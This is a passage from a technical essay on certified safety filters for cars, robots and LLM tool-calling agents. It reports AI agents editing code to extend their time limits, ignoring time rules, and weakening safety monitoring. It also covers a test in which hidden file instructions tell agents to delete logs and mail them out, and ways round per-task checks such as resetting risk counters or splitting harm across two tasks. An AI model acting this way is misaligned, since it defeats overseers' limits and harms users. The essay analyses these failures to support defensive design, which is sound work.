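Here k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs, and δ is the chance that at least one set doesn't contain the true probabilities. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, with 1,000 logged visits, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05. The radius is then about 0.129, and at most half of that, 0.064, can shift from the probability of the good outcome to that of the bad one. If the bad outcome occurs in 1% of the logged visits, the certificate must cover a probability of 7.4%. With 100,000 visits, it would have to cover about 1.6%.

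Robust value iteration is the same backward sweep, except that at every step it replaces P with the most dangerous distribution in the confidence set. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the result is an upper bound on the true risk from every state, for every controller that executes only permitted actions.

The certificate holds for any controller because the maximum in the recursion already covers the worst choice in every state, and a controller that uses memory or randomness can't do worse. As with the car's filter, an operator can therefore swap the controller and keep the certificate. The engineers may also design the filter from the same logs that certify it, since their choice of filter doesn't affect whether the confidence sets contain the truth. Baheri and Wei's procedure starts by permitting every action, then removes actions one at a time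 until the bound fits the risk budget, favouring removals that reduce risk most for the least loss of useful behaviour. It always succeeds, because a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk.

Their first test is a 7 × 7 grid with a 3 × 3 hazard in the middle. The agent has to travel between opposite corners, and its moves slip with probability 0.16. The horizon is T = 16 and the risk budget is 0.10. A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 0.072. Because the true probabilities are known, Baheri and Wei could compute the exact worst-case risk, which was 0.009. They repeated the test with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk was within both the certified risk and the budget every time. But the filter is conservative, since it forbids about half of all state-action pairs and its certified risk is eight times the exact worst case.

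The second test is a simulated file system where the agent must get confirmation before changing a production file. The agent can cause harm by, for example, deleting a file and then sending data out. None of the 4,000 logged episodes contained a harmful route, so a filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversary caused harm every time. The robust filter treated unseen actions as uncertain and blocked them where they could lead to harm.

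Baheri and Wei tested this filter on seven controllers for 150 episodes each: a scripted agent and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with each size run at two settings of randomness. In 39 of every 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% without the filter, and none of the 1,050 episodes run with it ended in harm. The filter did not reduce task success for the largest model. For the middle-sized model at one setting, it raised success from 3.3% to 38.7%, because a blocked call made the model go back and get the confirmation it had skipped.

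The models tested are small versions of Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024. Although the theorem does not depend on the model's ability, it does depend on the engineer's predicates, and a more capable model seems more likely to find a route to harm that they don't record. Baheri and Wei's statistical test for the first assumption caught the problem when they deliberately removed a predicate, but they say such a test can refute a set of predicates and never certify one.

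### A longer horizon

Baheri and Wei certify a single task with a fixed horizon and do not consider an outer loop. The rest of this section applies their result to an outer loop, an extension they neither make nor test.

Suppose first that the outer loop doubles the horizon on the grid from 16 calls to 32. The bound cannot fall, because a run that causes harm within 16 calls has also caused it within 32. The new bound isn't simply double the old 0.072, because calls 17 to 32 start wherever the first 16 ended, perhaps in a cell beside the hazard, where the risk is higher than at the start. This is the handover problem within a single task. The engineer has to run another 16 passes of the recursion, and if the result exceeds the budget, the filter must forbid more actions.

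Two of Baheri and Wei's results depend on the horizon T. In the first, the bound on the gap between the certificate and the true worst case grows in proportion to T/√M, where M is the number of logged episodes, so doubling the horizon requires four times as many episodes to keep the same accuracy. The second covers predicates that are only approximately sufficient. If the outcome probabilities can vary by up to η with the history, the certificate must be increased by up to Tη/2. For η = 0.01, this increase is at most 0.08 at 16 calls and 0.80 at 160.

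When an agent runs past the horizon, its certificate no longer holds, but this does not by itself make the agent dangerous. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) makes this point about agents that edit themselves.

The same growth appears in simpler filters. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that relies on a judge, usually another language model, to recognise harmful calls. If the judge misses each harmful call independently with probability m, the chance of at least one miss in H harmful calls is 1 − (1 − m)^H. A miss rate of 0.5% gives 4.9% over ten such calls and 39% over a hundred. The operator can keep this chance below δ by holding the miss rate per call to δ/H, but that limit quickly becomes hard to meet as H grows. When Ray calibrated 23 judges for a single decision, all of them had to block everything to meet a 5% limit.

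Ray also shows that calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor H. But this method assumes that the episodes in use resemble those in the calibration data, which may not hold if an agent lengthens its own episodes.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that Sakana AI's research agent of the same name sometimes overran its time limit and then tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its experiments faster. In one case it tried to extend the limit from two hours to four, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Some newer systems prevent the agent from changing such limits. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), for example, a protected core runs the agent's code in a sandbox, stops the agent once it has used up its allowance, and rejects any edit to the core itself.

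An agent can also move a deadline by mistake. In three of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), after the software condensed the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Early in a run, the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) acknowledged the rules about how long to spend on exploration, but they later ignored them.

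Designers nonetheless have good reasons to let an agent allocate time. *Organon* (2026) describes a self-improving search agent that went 35 attempts without progress on a geometry problem. It made progress after it began basing the computing time of each follow-up attempt on the budget of the attempt it built on. A sensible compromise is to let the agent divide up its time while the filter counts the calls and substitutes HALT when the count reaches T. The agent then cannot lengthen a task, but it may still be able to start another.

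### Ten tasks at 7.2 per cent

Let an outer loop run N tasks in a row, each with a certified risk of at most ε. If every task starts in a state that the certificate covers, the chance of getting through the next task without harm is at least 1 − ε, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the guarantee for the whole series:

P(no harm in N tasks) ≥ (1 − ε)^N

With the grid's certificate of 0.072, the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 0.928^10, or about 47%, for ten tasks and about 0.06% for a hundred. These are minimums, so the actual chance may be higher. The filter's true worst-case risk was 0.009, which gives 91% for ten tasks, but an operator who has only the logs does not know this risk.

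Even a clean test record can leave room for a small risk that adds up over many episodes. From 1,050 episodes without harm, Baheri and Wei infer with 95% confidence that the average risk across their seven controllers is at most 0.29% per episode. If the risk were that high, the chance of getting through another thousand episodes without harm would be about 5.5%.

The confidence level δ behaves differently from ε. If all tasks use the same logs, actions and predicates, all their certificates are valid whenever every confidence set contains the truth, so ten tasks have the same 95% confidence as one. If each new task brings new tools and needs its own logs, the ten 5% chances of failure can add up, and the confidence that all ten certificates are valid may be as low as 50%.

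To limit the risk over the whole series, the operator has to divide a total budget among the tasks. With exactly ten tasks, each can have a tenth of it. An outer loop that makes up its own tasks has no fixed number, so the allowances must shrink in such a way that their sum stays below ε however many tasks there are. One schedule that does this gives task n an allowance of

ε / (n(n + 1)) = ε · (1/n − 1/(n + 1))

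In the sum of the first N allowances, each −1/(n + 1) cancels the 1/n of the next task, leaving ε · (1 − 1/(N + 1)), which is always less than ε. For a total budget of 0.10 the allowances are:

| Task | Allowance | Total used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0667 |
| 3 | 0.0083 | 0.0750 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0833 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0909 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0990 |

The grid filter's certificate of 0.072 would be too high even for the first task. When Baheri and Wei recomputed the certificate for the same filter from 120,000 episodes, it fell to 0.023, which is low enough for the first task but not for the second. From the third task on, more data cannot help, because the filter's true worst-case risk of 0.009 exceeds the allowance of 0.0083. The operator must then forbid more actions with each new task. Because HALT is always available, the series can stay within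 its budget indefinitely, but the agent may do little except halt in the later tasks.

Even if a stricter filter left no true risk, the evidence needed would grow quickly. The tenth allowance is 1/55 of the first, so if the certificate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, reaching the tenth allowance takes about 3,000 times as many logs as reaching the first.

Other schedules distribute the budget differently, but the allowances must still approach zero, because infinitely many of them have to add up to a finite sum. The only exception is a task with a certified risk of exactly zero, which uses none of the budget. Certifying zero risk requires a filter under which no permitted sequence of actions can lead to harm, which is the software counterpart of staying inside S(K).

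*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same schedule to a system that repeatedly tests changes to itself and adopts those that appear to be improvements. The paper bounds the probability that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement. The proof adds up the error probabilities and does not need the attempts to be independent, so the system may choose each change based on all earlier results. The same reasoning allows an outer loop to choose its next task after seeing how the last one went. A gate that judges an endless series of changes must also remain useful, and *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) analyses how this conflicts with limiting the chance of a bad adoption.

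Wu and colleagues also simulated an improvement of fixed size. Their test detected it 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level the schedule allows for the tenth attempt.

The limit on lifetime risk holds only if the tasks are counted correctly. Wu and colleagues require the system to reserve each allowance before it sees the results, to count failed and interrupted attempts against the budget, and to keep the count through a restart. They store the count in a layer that the changes cannot rewrite. An outer loop needs the same protection, because an agent that can reset the count to task 1 gets the largest allowance again each time. A human may grant a new budget after a review, but the original limit on lifetime risk then no longer holds.

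### Harm that spans two tasks

The product (1 − ε)^N also assumes that each task starts in the state the predicates record. An outer loop can break this assumption without exceeding any allowance. In Baheri and Wei's file system, once the agent deletes a file, a predicate switches on and stays on. Deleting and then sending counts as harm. In their tests, the filter blocked the deletion. Another filter might allow deletions, because users need them, and forbid sending once the predicate is on. Within one task, this would prevent the harmful sequence just as well.

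The harmful sequence can also be split across two tasks. The outer loop's first task is to tidy a directory, and the agent deletes a file. The second task is to mail a report. If the software starts each task with a fresh transcript and sets all predicates to "no", the filter has no record of the deletion and permits the sending. Each task passes its own check, but together they complete the harmful sequence with certainty, even though their certified risks could sum to zero.

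The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply here because its first assumption has failed. The second task's possible outcomes depend on a deletion that its state no longer records. Baheri and Wei's test for missing predicates would also miss this gap if every logged episode began with a clean file system, because those logs would not show one task affecting another.

The predicates therefore have to describe the environment and persist for as long as the facts they record. One example in Ray's paper is a payment assistant with a daily limit for each recipient. The filter keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock supplies the date. If the limit is $1,000, two $600 payments to one recipient on the same day exceed it, whether the agent makes them in one task or two. If the total reset with each task, the filter would allow both payments when they were made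 in separate tasks.

Persistent predicates also change the starting state of the next task. With the deletion still on record, the mailing task begins in a state where the filter blocks sending. The certificate for a clean start does not apply here, so the engineer has to look up the value for the agent's current state. The risk there may be acceptably low, but only because the agent cannot send the report and has to HALT. If the outer loop assigns the two tasks to different agents, both filters need the same record. Otherwise, the second agent can send the report even though the first agent's deletion should have blocked it.

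## What happens when the agent chooses its own safe set

The outer loop has so far mostly left the allowed set K unchanged. Once it can rewrite K, it can tighten a limit when the car is already going too fast to meet it. It can also combine limits that the car can meet individually but not together, or choose a K that allows everything.

### Moving the line while the car is driving

At p = 70 m and v = 10 m/s, the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so it would come to rest at 82.5 m. This state is safe with the line at 100 m. Now the dispatcher moves the line to 80 m. Full braking is still the best action, but the car crosses the new line about 1.4 seconds later, at 4.5 m/s.

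The old proof was correct, and an engineer could write an equally correct one for the new line. But a filter's proof assumes that the system starts inside the safe set, and after the swap that may no longer be true. Someone has to check it again at the moment t of the handover:

x(t) ∈ S(K_new)

For the car this means 70 + v²/8 ≤ 80, or v ≤ √80, about 8.9 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s could have obeyed if the order had arrived by the time the car reached p = 67.5 m, a quarter of a second earlier.

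Widening a set needs no such check. If K lies inside a larger set K′, any policy that keeps the system in K forever also keeps it in K′, so S(K) lies inside S(K′). The dispatcher can move the line from 100 m to 120 m at any moment without making a safe car unsafe.

The outer loop can approve a change without checking the current state only if a worst-case version of the condition holds, S(K_old) ⊆ S(K_new). *STL-GCS* (2026), a planning framework for robots whose tasks have time windows, imposes a similar rule whenever the set of active tasks changes. The region allowed just before the switch must lie inside the region allowed just after it, so the planner shrinks the earlier region in advance. A car's filter could do the same if it had ten seconds' notice that the line would move to 80 m. If p + v²/8 was still no more than 80 when the notice arrived, the filter could keep it from rising above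 80. The filter can't prepare this way when a dispatcher invents limits on the spot, because it gets no notice.

Shrinking the safe set gradually helps some systems. *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) allows sudden changes only when the set grows. It allows gradual shrinkage if the boundary moves no faster than the system can move inwards. A robot that can drive in any direction at 1 m/s can retreat from a boundary advancing at 0.5 m/s, but not from one advancing at 2 m/s.

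The car can't move its stopping point back. Full braking only keeps that point, p + v²/8, where it is, and the car has no reverse gear. If the car can only just stop at 100 m and the line moves to 99 m, the car will end up past the line, however slowly the line moves.

A failed handover can leave a system outside its safe set. *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a controller with bounded inputs can return such a system to the safe set in finite time. This is useful when a robot is on a rug it should have avoided, but not when crossing the limit means falling off a cliff.

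Whether the outer loop should postpone narrowing the safe set depends on the reason for the change. If the new line is only a preference, the dispatcher can set it at 82.5 m instead, the tightest limit the car can still obey. If a lorry has just pulled out at 80 m, keeping the old line would keep the proof valid, but the car would still hit the lorry.

### Limits that clash

Let K₁ be the set of states with p ≤ 100, and let K₂ be the set with a minimum speed, v ≥ 5. From p = 0 and v = 5 m/s, the car can obey the first limit for ever by stopping, and the second for ever by holding its speed. It cannot obey both for ever, because at 5 m/s or more it covers the 100 m within 20 seconds. The same argument works from any other position, so there is no state from which the car can obey both limits for ever, and S(K₁ ∩ K₂) is empty.

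In general,

S(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ S(K₁) ∩ S(K₂)

To prove this, take any state in the set on the left. By definition, some policy keeps the system inside both K₁ and K₂ forever, whatever the disturbances. The same policy keeps the system inside each set individually, so the state belongs to both S(K₁) and S(K₂).

A state in S(K₁) ∩ S(K₂) has a policy for each limit, but the two policies may differ, as stopping and holding speed do, so the state may not be in the joint safe set. At p = 0, the overlap of the car's two safe sets contains every speed from 5 to 28.3 m/s, while the joint safe set contains none. *The method of characteristics revisited*, a work on viability theory, calls a set with an empty viability kernel a repeller. If a repeller is closed and bounded, there is a finite upper bound on how long any path can stay inside it. For a car that starts at p = 0 or beyond, the bound is 20 seconds.

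With two separate filters, the clash would not appear until near the end. The filter for the line lets the car hold 5 m/s until its stopping point reaches 100 m, at p = 96.9 m, after 19.4 seconds. From then on, that filter requires full braking, while the filter for the minimum speed forbids any braking.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) calls constraints on the control input compatible at a state if a single input satisfies them all. Compatibility at the present state is not enough to keep a system safe forever. The car's two filters, for example, are compatible for 19 seconds and then fail. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) requires every state in the safe set to have an admissible input that satisfies all the constraints.

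Limits can clash even when they leave plenty of safe states. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes a vehicle moving in a plane towards the corner where two walls meet. Its acceleration is at most 1 along each axis. To avoid either wall it must brake fully and swerve fully, but the two walls require swerves in opposite directions. If each wall makes an angle of 45° with its path, the vehicle is 0.25 units from the corner when the conflict appears, but it needs 0.5 units to stop in a straight line. It could have stopped if it had slowed down earlier, but neither wall's filter required that.

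Their remedy is to design each filter as if the vehicle had weaker actuators, so that the combined requirements fit within its real capacity. This works under certain conditions, including that the limits do not push the controls in opposing directions. When these conditions fail, an iterative algorithm removes the states where the limits still conflict. For the car's line and minimum speed, any such algorithm would have to remove every state.

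Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower bounds on several quantities are always compatible if the system can control each quantity independently. Their result assumes unlimited control inputs, and the car has only one input to control both position and speed.

Adding limits at run time is therefore risky. Isaly, Ghanbarpour and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility and Continuity of Feedback Controllers Defined by Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, say that engineers should check during design that one input can satisfy every limit. The algorithm in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) runs once, offline, and its result covers only the limits it was given. If an outer loop adds another, compatibility has to be checked again.

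Checking every pair of limits in advance would not be enough either. Suppose a robot that cannot reverse arrives at a T-junction with orders not to enter the left corridor, not to enter the right corridor and not to block the junction. It can obey any two of these orders, but not all three. A list of 20 possible limits has more than a million combinations. An algorithm that combines shields at run time avoids preparing for all of them, but the system has to wait or keep moving while the algorithm runs.

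Engineers can also relax the limits slightly whenever no input satisfies them all. The controller can then always find an input, but Isaly and colleagues point out that relaxing the limits gives up the safety guarantee.

Software agents can face the same clash. An agent on a server that keeps writing logs might have orders never to delete a log file and never to let the disk become more than 90% full. It can obey the first order indefinitely by letting the disk fill up, or the second by deleting old logs. If it cannot add storage or stop the server, it will eventually have to break one of them.

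### A safe set that forbids nothing

Suppose the dispatcher removes the line altogether. K then contains every state, so S(K) does too, and the filter allows every action. The theorem that the car never leaves S(K) is still true, but only vacuously, because there are no states outside S(K).

Every widening of K satisfies the handover condition, so the condition does not help here. Moving the line from 100 m to 1,000 m passes the check whatever the car is doing, and so does removing the line. A check that makes handovers safe therefore needs a separate restriction on who may widen K.

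The certificate for tool calls has the same weakness. If the outer loop decides which states are unsafe and lists none, the risk in Baheri and Wei's backward sweep starts at 0 everywhere and stays there. The procedure for removing dangerous actions then stops without removing any. The task also uses none of the lifetime risk budget, so the agent could run any number of such tasks. Collecting more logs would not expose the error, which is in the definition of harm rather than the estimated probabilities.

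A safe set can also fail to restrict one hazard while correctly restricting the rest. For example, an outer loop might keep every limit on deleting files but drop the predicate that records whether private data has left the company. This is harder to notice than an empty safe set, which soon leaves the filter with no action to permit. When K forbids too little, the filter rarely intervenes, so the logs look like those of a well-behaved agent.

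An agent rewarded for finishing tasks will usually do better under looser limits, so a search over possible limits seems likely to favour looser ones unless something else counts against them. An agent may also loosen its limits because it misreads instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

A partial defence is to keep a list of states that every K must exclude, such as the car at 150 m, and reject any proposed set that contains one. The agent must not be able to change the list, and the list only covers hazards that someone has thought of.

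A model can produce a vacuous safe set without any incentive to do so. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, could recognise when a robot arm had broken a limit stated in words. They showed eleven models 500 scenes in which the arm was supposed to leave certain objects undisturbed. In half of the scenes, the arm had disturbed at least one of them.

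| Model | Failures recognised | Safe scenes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |

The last two models classified every scene as safe, so a filter that used either one to define failure would have excluded nothing in this test. A filter that used RoboBrain2.0 would have blocked most harmless behaviour. Newer models may do better, but even the most accurate model here missed more than 40% of failures.

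### Limits taken from language

Still, there is a good case for letting a model infer limits from what people say. A fixed K does not cover any hazard its designers left out, and many hazards depend on the place and the people in it. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, a limit that the robot's map of walls and furniture does not contain.

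In this system, the language model GPT-4o translates each instruction into a short form with fields for the type of limit, the object, a buffer distance and maximum speeds. A perception module finds the object in the camera images and places it on a map. A safety filter then simulates possible movements over a short horizon and changes the robot's planned action if it would break a limit. People can read and correct the form, which is harder when the limits are encoded in a neural network.

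Feng and colleagues tested this in simulated homes, gardens and public spaces, with five runs for each instruction. They compared it with a filter that was given only the ordinary collision limits. The table shows how often each robot stayed within the spoken limit for a whole run.

| Type of limit | Example | With language | Collision limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | Avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 25% |
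| Position relative to an object | Do not go beneath ladders | 100% | 80% |
| Buffer distance | Keep 0.25 m away from cars | 100% | 0% |
| Speed | Move slowly near the sofa | 93% | 17% |
| Combination | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 33% |
| Implied danger | Fruit can fall from the trees | 100% | 0% |

These are strong results, though some rows are based on only ten runs. Obedience also sometimes kept the robot from its goal. When dangers were implied, it reached the goal in only 60% of runs, because the forbidden region was sometimes too large or the filter kept overriding the planner.

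GPT-4o produced correct limits in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. The system has it ask when instructions are ambiguous or conflict, which is sensible but only catches conflicts that are visible in the wording. "Never pass 100 m" and "never drop below 5 m/s" conflict because of the equations of motion, which the wording doesn't show.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their filter cannot formally guarantee lasting safety, because its horizon is finite and it samples plans at random. They rely on the robot's ability to stop within a few steps. In their simulations, they gave every instruction at the start of the run, so they did not test changing the limits mid-run.

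Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, did test this. In their system, a vision-language model draws a box around whatever the user has described, and a depth camera projects the box onto the floor. The robot adds this area to its forbidden states and recomputes its safe set. To save time, it starts from the previous value function, since a new obstacle usually changes only the values nearby.

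The forbidden area depended heavily on the wording. When the user asked the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights" in a home gym, the model marked an area 0.83 times the true size. For "exercise station", it marked an area 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. An area that is too large mainly prevents the robot from completing its task, but one that is too small leaves part of the hazard inside the safe set K.

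In the timing test, the user gave the command 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run, and the safe set took 3 seconds to update. The robot avoided the area when the command came at 6 or 9 seconds. The command at 12 seconds came too late for the robot to avoid the area completely, so the filter could only try to get it out as fast as possible.

A delay of this kind makes the handover condition stricter. If the car's filter also took 3 seconds to adopt the line at 80 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s would cover another 30 m under the old limits, so the order would have to arrive by p = 37.5 m instead of 67.5 m. A cautious driver could start braking as soon as the order came in, but a filter still using the old safe set would not intervene.

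Tabbara and colleagues avoid the recomputation by training one filter for many limits. Its learned value function takes the camera images and the text of the limit as inputs, so the same scene can have different values under different limits. If the value of a proposed action is too low, the filter samples alternatives and, from those it classifies as safe, picks the one closest to the original. They use a separate filter because adding a safety instruction to a robot policy's own prompt may have little effect on its actions.

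In one task, a robot arm had to move a block without touching certain objects. The arm hit a forbidden object in 76% of episodes without a filter and in 46% with one, but the filter also lowered its success rate from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the filter reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%. The filter did respond to the instruction rather than avoiding everything. In a further test of the block task, the arm touched 74% of the objects it was free to touch and 26% of the forbidden ones. When the researchers used objects that were not in the filter's training data, the arm touched 52% of the forbidden ones.

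For these trials, the researchers defined failure by distances measured in the simulator, because the vision-language models had proved too unreliable. The errors therefore came from the filter, which had been trained with a correct definition of failure. Tabbara and colleagues say the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey its limits. They also found that limits could conflict when two forbidden objects stood close together, and the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

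Santos and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both use language only to add limits to a fixed set of collision limits. This is a good rule because a misinterpreted instruction cannot make driving into a wall acceptable. But every new limit narrows K, so it can arrive too late or conflict with an earlier one. Mistakes can also accumulate. In Santos and colleagues' system, an area marked four times too large stays forbidden. Feng and colleagues cap the number of active limits, so a system that runs for long enough must refuse a new limit or drop an old one.

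The filter also needs a ranking of its limits for when it cannot keep them all. Feng and colleagues score a plan by its smallest safety margin over the horizon and count spoken and collision limits alike. If the robot is already half a metre inside a forbidden area, no plan can score better than −0.5, so a plan that also takes it 0.3 m into a wall can score the same as one that avoids the wall. Ranking the limits would prevent this. If the line at 100 m is fixed and the line at 80 m comes from a spoken request, the car at 70 m and 10 m/s should brake fully and stop at 82.5 m, past the requested line but short of the fixed one.

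## What happens when the environment changes and stopping is no longer safe

For the car, the environment model describes the brakes, the road and the wind. For a software agent, it describes what each tool call can do. The model can become inaccurate when an outer loop changes the environment by sending the car down a different road or giving the agent a new tool. It can also become inaccurate without anyone deciding to change the environment, such as when it starts to rain.

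The proof holds only under conditions where the model's assumptions hold. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020) call this set of conditions a validated operating region in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*.

### The same car on a wet road

At p = 75 m and v = 12 m/s, the car needs 12²/(2 · 4) = 18 m to stop on a dry road, so it comes to rest at 93 m. If rain reduces its braking from 4 m/s² to 2 m/s², it needs 36 m, so it crosses the line at about 6.6 m/s with the brakes fully on and comes to rest at 111 m.

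Write S₄ and S₂ for the safe sets with braking of 4 m/s² and 2 m/s². S₂ lies inside S₄, because a car that can brake hard can also brake gently. A road that dries out therefore needs no new check, but a road that gets wet does. The handover condition has the same form as when the line moves: at the moment t when braking drops, the car must satisfy

x(t) ∈ S₂, or p + v²/4 ≤ 100

At 75 m this allows at most 10 m/s. A car travelling at 12 m/s must start braking by 64 m on the wet road and by 82 m on the dry one. For the 18 m between those points, or 1.5 seconds, a filter built for the dry road lets the car keep going at 12 m/s even though it can no longer stop in time on the wet road.

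An engineer could assume braking of 2 m/s² in the proof from the start. The car would then have to drive more slowly everywhere (at p = 0 the limit falls from 28.3 m/s to 20 m/s), and ice could still reduce its braking below 2 m/s².

### Operating domains and monitors

Engineers usually deal with this by stating where and when the system may run. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the formally specified conditions under which designers intend an automated system to operate safely. The car's ODD might be a dry road with braking of at least 4 m/s², and a robotaxi's might list streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

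The industrial standards that Hess and colleagues survey also require the system to detect when it is approaching the edge of its ODD or leaving it. It must then start a fallback that leads to a "minimal risk condition", which for a car usually means standing still. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the term refers only to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

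Nobody can write a complete ODD for a public road, because some situations are too rare to predict and the rest are too numerous to list. Hess and colleagues give erratic drivers, sudden weather changes and infrastructure faults as examples. Designers can refine the list as they learn, but they may still miss some hazards.

A monitor checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold. The car's monitor could compare the deceleration it measures with the expected 4 m/s². Suppose the car holds 12 m/s until 82 m, where the dry-road filter begins full braking. The monitor measures 2 m/s² almost at once and reports that the proof no longer applies. But the last safe moment to brake was 1.5 seconds earlier, at 64 m, so the car crosses the line at 8.5 m/s and stops at 118 m. A faster monitor would not help, because it could not measure the deceleration until the car braked.

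The car could test its brakes earlier. If it brakes fully at 60 m and decelerates at only 2 m/s², it can keep braking and stop at 96 m. Gentle braking would not distinguish the two roads, because the car can decelerate at 1 m/s² on either. A rain sensor or a weather forecast can give an earlier but less direct warning. Without such evidence, the car has to stay inside S₂ until it confirms that the road is dry.

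Laine and colleagues apply the same idea to a loss of sensing, using the example of a car that has to avoid a cat. An ordinary plan may steer through a spot where the cat could have gone, relying on the sensors to show that it isn't there. If the sensors fail halfway through, that plan may no longer be safe. Their method computes everywhere the cat could get to from its last known position, then finds the states from which the car can avoid all those places without seeing the cat again. While the car stays among these states, it has a safe manoeuvre even if it loses sight of the cat without warning. It still has to detect that its sensors have failed, which Laine and colleagues leave to other methods.

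### When stopping is the hazard

A monitor is useful only if a safe action is available when it raises an alarm. Fail-closed design assumes that the fallback is always safe. Full braking is safe for the car only because the line is its one limit. If the car also had a minimum speed, it could not stop without breaking that limit.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, concludes that no response is safe in every situation. A robot can cause harm by freezing while it is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. It needs a transition suited to the task, such as putting the load down before it stops.

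A parked car is normally safe, but two incidents in San Francisco show how a road vehicle's fallback can go wrong in opposite ways.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

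The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the car's decisions in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. After a collision, the software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where, and how severe the impact seemed. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop. After a side collision, the car could instead move to the edge of the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

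Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision system detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system wrongly placed her beside the car and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where stopping was acceptable, but the software did not recognise this because its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car had stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person, but this made no difference because after a collision the system treats everything that isn't a vehicle as a person. The failure was that the system relied on having her location right, and it was wrong. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback if nobody is under the car or in its way, and the software wrongly judged that this condition was met.

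A monitor eventually stopped the car, but too late. The pedestrian's body held back one wheel, and the growing mismatch between wheel speeds triggered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. By then the car had been pulling over for about four seconds, and it took another three to come to rest. Koopman notes that without this stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

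Cruise recalled 950 units to change the software that chose the response. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would have stayed where it was with the update. The company estimated that the flaw could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing probably would not have found an error that rare. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly on the grounds that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025, when NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

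Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to make the car pull over. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, another robotaxi company, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for an answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

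Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the utilities regulator that between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Some of these had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

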